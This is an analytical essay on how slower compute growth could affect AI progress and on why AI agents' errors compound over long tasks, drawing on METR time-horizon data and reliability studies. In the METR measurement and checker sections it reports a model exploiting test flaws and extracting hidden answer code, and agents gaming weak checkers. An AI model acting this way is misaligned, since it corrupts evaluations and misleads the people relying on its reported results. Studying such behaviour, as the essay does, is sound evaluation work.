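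The balance could change within a couple of years. For compute sales to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, capital expenditure would have to grow by 60% to 90% a year, depending on how fast chips improve. Lenders would have to supply much of the increase.

Demand could also become the limit. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the compute built through 2027 served paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Unless prices fall a long way or demand grows even faster, chip makers could go from having more orders than they can fill to having too few. If waits for memory and advanced chips got shorter and rental prices for compute fell, that would be an early sign that demand was becoming the limit. If rental prices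 stayed high, a lack of money would be the likelier cause of the shorter waits.

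## What slower compute growth would do to progress

AI companies may at some point buy compute more slowly because they run short of money, chips or customers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, but companies may sharply cut the investment that pays for this growth if revenue disappoints. Training compute would then grow much more slowly, and further gains would depend more on better algorithms for training and running models.

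Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year, according to the same report. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies this gain by the gains from better chips and higher spending, and estimates that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. If algorithms account for a factor of three, effective compute could in principle keep tripling every year even after companies stopped adding chips.

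But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A shortage of compute could therefore slow progress in algorithms as well. Before the current boom, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warned that more efficient hardware and algorithms probably wouldn't fully make up for slower growth in compute.

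### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what happens if algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute. They measure progress by the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, developed the measure and bases it mostly on software tasks. One of the measure's creators cautions in a note for METR (2026) that the time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently.

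The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

In the second, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute *E* and on how far algorithms have already come:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means new ideas become harder to find at a faster rate. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate of *A*, which is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. This rate is constant only if *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*.

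Now let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute (*A* × *C*) rises by 1%. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at rate *g*, then

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a steady rate. If both growth rates were constant, the number that links them, γ(1 + λ/β), must have been constant too. As long as that number doesn't change, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

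Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so the exponent linking compute growth to time horizon growth is about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon grows 4^0.89, or 3.4-fold, a year and doubles about every seven months. If compute growth slows to half that rate on a log scale, compute doubles each year, and the time horizon grows about 1.85-fold a year and doubles about every 14 months.

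Slower compute growth would delay long tasks and high success rates the most. In 2025 the best models could do tasks of about 2.5 hours with a 50% success rate. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, requires six doublings of task length, which would take three and a half years at the old pace and seven at the slower one. At an 80% success rate, models started from about 25 minutes and need nearly nine doublings, which would take five years at the old pace and ten at the slower one.

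Whitfill and colleagues based their own projection on OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. They project that models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. Models would reach an 80% success rate on those tasks seven years later than the old trend implies.

The main empirical check used two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. Time horizon rose with compute at roughly the predicted constant rate over a 10,000-fold range, though it leveled off a little at the top. If that leveling off is real, delays would be much longer, with week-long tasks at a 50% success rate coming seven years late instead of two.

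More recent data fit the model less well. According to METR, time horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026, doubling every three and a half months. For the proportional rule to hold, the growth rate of compute would have had to double too. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending has been growing three- to fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, which looks similar to the earlier trend after allowing for better chips. Something other than total compute seems to have sped up progress, at least for a while.

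### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The model leaves out research labor. With human researchers included, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could matter more. A laboratory could have millions of them, and if they could make up for scarce experiments, AI research might accelerate without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume this won't happen.

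The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and laboratories respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, like cooks and stoves, and the scarce input eventually limits output.

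The table shows how much research effort a laboratory gets from more labor if its compute stays fixed and the two inputs matter equally at the start:

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 100 times the labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
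| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | None |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the 32-fold ceiling as its example, and the other figures come from the same formula. An elasticity of 0.83 limits how much progress can speed up, but the limit is high enough for the speed-up to offset a serious slowdown in compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee. On that basis, their estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make compute and labor substitutes.

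They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. A researcher may need to test an idea on a model nearly as large as the largest ones, and such tests get more expensive as those models grow. The price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a larger share of their money on experiments, as they would if experiments were indispensable. The estimate for σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

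Neither number deserves much weight. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This assumption most weakens the estimate near zero, because it fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, so the method couldn't detect an increase over time.

The disagreement is mainly about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and they may get better at it.

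Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that favors the pessimists. Past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs more than small ones, so better algorithms might help little without the compute to exploit them. But laboratories may have found algorithms that favor large runs because they expected to keep scaling up. If compute were scarce, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well on small runs, as university researchers already do.

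Even if compute isn't a bottleneck, ideas may get harder to find faster than AI systems get better at finding them. Once AI does all the research, whether this happens depends on the ratio λ/β. If the ratio is above 1, each improvement adds enough research capacity to make the next one come sooner, and if it is below 1, progress slows. The estimate for OpenAI is 0.95, while Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If those higher values held and nothing else limited it, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

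AI doesn't yet speed up research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after a gain of roughly 16 points over early 2025. That works out at about 9% a point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. At 15% a point, the same gain would have made them more than nine times as productive. The return per point seems to be rising, though, so AI could reach the threshold within a few model generations.

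AI systems that do research also run on chips, so slower compute growth would limit how many can run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how better technology could offset this limit by getting more research from each chip and by shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. The paper leaves out experiments, so it can't show whether these systems would have enough compute to test their ideas.

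### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), reached a pessimistic forecast with a simpler argument. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In 2026 it planned to use 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips at a site in Abilene, Texas. That is about 160 times as much compute in four years, or 3.55-fold growth a year.

Cheaper computing accounts for only about 1.4-fold of that yearly growth, and higher spending accounts for the rest. If the trend continued, a single training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 figure was barely plausible and the 2030 figure impossible without a transformative commercial success. Once spending stopped rising, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 would take until about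 2050.

He also expected text to run out. The most compute-efficient designs use only a small part of the model for each token and need more training data. A model making full use of a 2028 system would need about 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest disclosed datasets held about 40 trillion. Developers can repeat data, but the benefit diminishes after about five passes.

Two commenters raised good objections to the essay. One expected chip makers' profit margins to shrink if spending stopped growing, and estimated that compute would then grow 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would be complete by about 2045 instead of 2050. The other thought progress would lag behind compute by two or three years, because laboratories take time to learn how to use what they have bought. If compute growth dropped by 2029, progress might not look much slower until 2031 or 2032.

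Spending in 2026 has weakened the argument that cost will slow compute growth. A $140 billion system would take less than a fifth of what the five largest hyperscalers are spending this year. The $770 billion system still looks out of reach, since it would take nearly all of that spending to train one company's models.

However, Nesov's technical timetable may have been slightly too optimistic. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an online discussion, includes a forecast that training systems will draw about two gigawatts in 2028, instead of the five that the trend implies, and will reach five by 2030. A two-year delay is much milder than a slowdown lasting until 2050.

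### Returns to reinforcement learning and inference

Laboratories can also spend compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and it doesn't need more human text. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) attributed the major capability gains of the preceding months to a rapid increase in compute for this training.

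Nesov had doubted that reinforcement learning would go far. He pointed to a 2025 experiment in which models tried each problem many times and succeeded if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better when they had few attempts, but the original models overtook them at between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggested that the training mostly helped models find answers they could already reach occasionally. That would still be worth a lot to customers, who can rarely check 400 answers to find the right one.

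Later results make a low ceiling on gains from reinforcement learning less likely. GPT-5 scored only about 25% on the FrontierMath benchmark in 2025, and models have since reached 94%. Larger and better base models probably account for some of that improvement, but any ceiling on reinforcement learning clearly hasn't stopped progress on problems with checkable answers. There is less evidence for work such as strategic planning, where no program can check whether an answer is good.

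Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much each further increase in compute improves performance. For ordinary training on text, performance has followed predictable curves across six orders of magnitude of model size, but Cunningham and colleagues note that the equivalent curves for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

Some of the recent gains may be hard to repeat. A laboratory that uses 5% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold, without buying more chips, by raising the share to 50%. After that, raising the share can at most double the amount, and further growth depends on total compute. Such a shift toward reinforcement learning would help explain why time horizons rose so quickly in 2025 while total compute kept to its usual trend, and it would mean that the faster pace was temporary.

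Spending more on inference, by letting a finished model work longer on a problem, also has limits. METR tested this by asking agents to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Each 1% improvement takes about $2,500 of labor when people work on the same problem. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but gained almost nothing more after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, and newer models may keep finding improvements for longer. Still, it suggests that a laboratory short of compute can't simply buy progress by running more copies of today's models.

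### If investment continues, levels off or falls

The table uses numbers from Whitfill and colleagues' model to estimate roughly how different levels of spending would affect progress. It starts from fourfold yearly growth in compute and assumes that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. The third column ties algorithmic progress to compute, as the model does. The last column assumes that researchers, human or AI, keep improving algorithms at the old rate however little compute they have.

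| Laboratories' yearly spending on research and training compute | Compute growth per year | Time-horizon doubling if algorithms slow with compute | Doubling if algorithms don't slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly triples | 4-fold | 7 months | 7 months |
| Grows by 43% | 2-fold | 14 months | 9 months |
| Levels off | 1.4-fold | 28 months | 11 months |
| Falls by 29% | None | Growth eventually stops | 14 months |

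The truth probably lies between the two columns on the right. Small experiments have some value, but it's hard to believe that researchers could keep improving algorithms as fast with no extra compute. If spending levels off, a doubling time of one to two years seems a reasonable guess. AI would keep improving, but laboratories would take much longer to reach the abilities that could justify their largest commitments.

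After a crash, the installed chips would remain and rent for less, so a laboratory that survived could get more compute for each dollar. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* projects that models in 2031 will use 200 to 400 times as much compute as those in use when it was written, and suggests that a burst bubble might reduce this by a factor of three. If compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of three is less than a year's growth. That estimate seems too mild for a crash in which lenders withdrew and laboratories failed, but a fall in investment needn't undo earlier gains in compute.

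The OECD has prepared four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report* includes these scenarios and treats them as plausible. A sharp drop in investment is one possible cause of a stall, in which AI in 2030 would quickly do tasks that take people hours but still need considerable help. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems already complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, so the stall scenario now describes something close to the present. If progress continues at its recent pace, AI in 2030 would do many professional tasks that take a person a month.

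Time horizons alone will be slow to show which path the industry is on. Both columns of the table give the same doubling time while compute keeps growing fourfold a year, and they differ only after a slowdown. If progress lags compute by two or three years, a laboratory could still seem to be progressing normally long after its compute growth had slowed.

Laboratories could provide better evidence sooner. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring laboratories to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor. Data on whether experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do would be especially useful. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and comparing their progress. Laboratories could more easily ask managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers,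 twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone gave most of the benefit of doubling both, slower compute growth would matter much less than Whitfill and colleagues' model implies.

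## How reliable AI output is and why errors add up

A model that completes a long task half the time is still far from dependable, because small chances of error add up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failed step ruins the result, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, the same task succeeds 90% of the time.

The same arithmetic makes small gains in accuracy valuable. An agent whose steps each succeed with probability *p* has an even chance of finishing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the length of task the agent can finish with the same even chance of success, though it looks like a minor improvement on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) therefore argues that short tests can make progress look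 slower than it is.

### A constant rate of failure

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to METR's time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it would take a skilled person. The agent's chance of success then halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, called the half-life. If the half-life is *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

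METR's 50% horizon is this half-life, *h*. The horizon at any other success rate *p* is *h* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5). If an agent completes half of 24-hour tasks, its 80% horizon is about 7.7 hours and its 99% horizon is about 21 minutes. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so the agent would complete a quarter of 48-hour tasks.

Ord's model fitted METR's early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. He found that his curve matched the data about as well as METR's, although it uses one number for each AI model instead of two.

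Later measurements fit Ord's model less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The constant failure rate in Ord's model would make them only about three times shorter. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than the model implies.

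Ord has since changed his mind, concluding this year that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Zhao also cites an analysis that replaces Ord's curve with exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), where *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls during the task if κ is below 1. The estimates of κ were 0.6 to 0.9 for the best AI models and about 0.37 for people.

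The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 24 hours:

| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon with κ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.7 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 90% | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 99% | 21 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes | 14 seconds |

If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, the agent would complete 31% of 48-hour tasks, compared with 25% at a constant rate. But for the same 50% horizon, it would complete fewer short tasks, which are the ones a customer might want to hand over without checking.

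### Repairing mistakes

In Ord's original model, one failed part ruins the whole task, but real agents can sometimes correct their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but fixes nine out of ten of those mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the agent's success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%.

That kind of repair lowers the failure rate but keeps it constant. The rate falls during a task only if later work exposes earlier mistakes, as when a programmer runs a test and finds a bug from the day before. People may be good at catching mistakes this way. METR's human testers completed about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but this seems to be a slip, because his own formula gives 0.4%.) Ord points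 out that the testers also differed in skill, which could produce the same pattern without any repair.

Zhao shows that differences between tasks cause a similar problem for AI. Imagine that half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 32 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of two hours. The agent completes 58% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would complete 12% of 16-hour tasks, but it completes 36%, nearly all of them easy ones. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. METR's curves therefore can't show whether agents become less likely to fail as they work.

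### What METR has measured

METR gives agents 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people doing most of the same tasks. It runs an agent about six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time people need. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had so few tasks of that length.

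METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five tasks that long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

Cheating has made the newest results even harder to interpret. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. According to Metavert, the model's 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust.

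The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in them could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours.

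In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements with longer, more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but models do worse when a task calls for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

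### Success rates in real work

METR's tasks are more clearly defined than the work in most jobs. They come with full instructions, and a program can score the result. METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures from the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

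Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data and similar data from Google to estimate horizons for real work of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's measurements gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September, which is 133 times his OpenAI estimate and 177 times his Google estimate. When he matches the benchmark estimate to the models each company was using, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

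The 80% threshold probably exaggerates the difference. Some real requests are vague or impossible, which Naam lists among the objections to his analysis. If nobody could complete 15% of the requests as written, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80%, however short the tasks were. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of nearly three hours, which is much less discouraging than 12 minutes. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be about 50 minutes. The much lower 12-minute figure makes sense if agents are good at some kinds of work and bad at others, as the 79% and 75% suggest.

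The newest models still fall short in ordinary office work too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Measuring reliability directly

Two agents can have the same average success rate and be very different to work with. One might always succeed at 80 tasks out of 100 and always fail at the other 20, so a customer can learn which tasks to give it. The other might succeed at each task 80% of the time, so the customer never knows which result is wrong.

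In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) developed measures that separate such cases. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions five ways, and made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time. They also asked agents how confident they were in their results.

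To measure consistency, they calculated (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the results. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first agent in the example above would score 1 and the second 0.36.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much faster. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Results varied by type of reliability:

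| What Rabanser and colleagues measured | What they found |
|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | Low in all models, with little improvement |
| Coping with tool failures | Already near the maximum for most models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Varies widely, with modest gains in the latest models |
| Confidence that matches the average success rate | Clearly better in recent models |
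| Higher confidence on tasks that succeed than on those that fail | Better on τ-bench, no better on GAIA |
| Breaking rules, such as charging the wrong amount | Much rarer in the latest models |

An agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. To reduce checking, a customer needs an agent that is less confident when it is wrong, and progress on that has been uneven.

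The flat overall score makes the lack of progress look worse than it is for most customers. An agent that always fails at a task gets full marks for consistency, and its consistency score drops to 0.36 when it improves enough to succeed four times out of five. The overall score also rewards agents for taking similar steps and using similar amounts of compute each time, which matters to an auditor but not to someone who only wants the right answer. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and one agent setup for each. Still, their results are good evidence that higher average accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a company can leave a model unsupervised.

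### Why models guess

Models give false answers partly because of the way developers score them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests reward a guess over an answer of "I don't know", so training for high scores produces models that guess.

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It can reliably answer 70 and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. If it guesses, it scores 76 and gives 24 false answers on average. If it answers "I don't know" to those 30, it scores 70 and gives no false answers. A developer who chooses the version with the higher average score will therefore choose the one that gives false answers.

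Taking off points for wrong answers reverses this. If each wrong answer loses three points, the guessing model scores only 4, while the honest one still scores 70. In general, if a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*), or 75% in this case. Kalai and colleagues want the best-known benchmarks to change their scoring. They think adding separate tests for false answers won't be enough, because developers will still compete on the main benchmarks.

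Graders can also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how training can favor long, confident answers if the people or models grading them prefer that style.

### Why long tasks go wrong

Sinha and colleagues gave models both the facts and the plan for a task, so that they only had to carry out a long series of simple steps and missing knowledge couldn't explain their failures. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the text they were working from. Larger models could carry out more steps but were still affected by their earlier mistakes, while models trained to reason before answering largely avoided this problem.

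Zhao found that longer tasks can make reasoning models less accurate too. He gave the open-weight model Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations, in which a 24-step task was exactly the first half of a 48-step task. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when it continued to step 48. On a second model, with chains of 48 and 96 steps, the drop was about 32 percentage points. The largest cause in both models was the longer list of numbers in the instructions.

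When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to about the level of the shorter task. Both models are small and the task is artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier agents. But the experiment suggests that dividing a long job into parts and checking each result before starting the next can reduce errors.

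### Buying reliability with compute

A company can also run an agent several times. Suppose each attempt independently succeeds 90% of the time. If the company makes three attempts and takes the majority answer, it is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). If it has a perfect checker, only one of the three attempts has to be correct, so its success rate is 99.9% (1 − 0.1³).

| Success of one attempt | Majority of three | Three attempts and a perfect checker |
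|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 78.4% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 93.6% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 99.97% | 99.9999% |

Voting makes an agent less accurate if the agent is usually wrong and its wrong answers agree. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, rather than reports or business plans.

Checking each step helps far more than repeating the whole task. An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes 37% of 100-step tasks. Allowing three attempts at the whole task, with a perfect checker at the end of each, raises that to about 75%. If the checker instead examines every step and the agent retries each failed step once, the success rate is 99%, and the agent does only about 1% more work. Most of the extra work is in the checking, because the checker must examine 100 results per attempt instead of one.

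Three attempts take three times the inference compute, so a shortage of compute limits how much companies can improve reliability this way. But the price of a given level of ability is falling so fast that three attempts next year may cost less than one does today. Errors shared across attempts and unreliable checkers are more lasting obstacles.

### Shared errors

A model's repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent, because whatever misled it the first time will often mislead it again. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

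If the AI succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate would be 50%. If attempts were independent, three tries and a perfect checker would raise that to 87.5%. Under METR's pattern, they would raise it to only 62.5%, and even unlimited tries could not raise it above 67%. Taking a majority vote instead of using a checker would leave the rate at 50%.

Other data also suggest that repeated runs share errors. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Shared errors help customers in one way, because an agent that has succeeded at a task once is more likely to succeed again than its average suggests. Zhao cites another analysis in which the task length at which agents had an even chance of succeeding four times in a row was about 2.3 times shorter than for a single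 success. It would have been four times shorter if the runs were independent and the failure rate were constant.

A company can reduce shared errors by using models from different developers, though models trained on similar data are likely to share some mistakes. Running more copies of one model helps mainly with random errors.

### Imperfect checkers

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts one wrong answer in five. With a 90% success rate per attempt, three tries give a correct result 97.8% of the time, compared with 99.9% with a perfect checker. Further tries barely help, because nearly all the remaining errors are wrong answers the checker has already accepted.

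With the same checker, a much larger share of accepted answers is wrong when tasks are hard. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time, each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a correct answer and an 18% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. If it can retry until an answer passes, 64% of the answers the company accepts will be wrong.

Agents can also find weaknesses in the checker, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Training against a flawed checker may make this worse, since it rewards any output that passes. Even established benchmarks can have bad answer keys. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

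Good checkers exist for some kinds of work. A program that verifies formal mathematical proofs is close to perfect, and software tests catch many bugs but not all. No comparable checker exists for a legal strategy or a new research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results, but was less certain about the model's ability to automate AI research as a whole.

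### Whether errors are inherent

Some researchers argue that language models will always make errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model with well-calibrated probabilities must produce some false statements, even if its training data contain no errors. The proof applies to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday. If the date appears only once in the training data, the model has no pattern to help it tell the true date from a plausible false one.

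This limits what a model can do from memory, but it doesn't prevent the model from looking up the date or answering "I don't know." Kalai, who also worked on the 2025 paper, now puts much of the blame for persistent errors on scoring, which developers can change. The 2023 paper also argues, correctly, that a model that gives every possible text some probability must occasionally produce a false one. This would be true even of a model that made one mistake in a trillion answers.

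How often AI fails matters more to customers than whether it can ever be error-free, and its failure rate on METR's tasks has fallen quickly. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of tasks agents can complete 80% of the time (their 80% horizon) grew about as fast as their 50% horizon, so agents also became more reliable on tasks of a given length. In Ord's model, an agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon fails at about half of one-hour tasks, while an agent with Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon fails at about 6%.

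To succeed at 99% of one-hour tasks, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 69 hours if its failure rate is constant, or 283 hours if κ is 0.75. Those horizons are about 2.5 and 4.6 doublings beyond that of Opus 4.6. If each doubling takes four to seven months, agents would reach them between the end of 2026 and late 2028. This assumes that a curve fitted mostly to 50% and 80% success still holds at 99%, which nobody has tested.

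The evidence therefore better supports the view that errors shrink with scale and training than the view that they are a fixed property of language models, at least for work with checkable answers. The support is much weaker for work that depends on judgment. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks grew between June and October, but far more slowly than the benchmark trend predicted. Consistency across repeated runs has also improved little.

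## Whether errors limit what customers will pay

To decide whether AI is worth using for a job, a customer needs four numbers. Doing the job by hand costs *H*. An AI attempt costs *a*, checking the result costs *v*, and the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. After a failure someone has to do the job by hand anyway, so the average cost with AI is *a* + *v* + (1 − *p*) × *H*. The customer saves money when this is less than *H*, which simplifies to

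*a* + *v* < *p* × *H*

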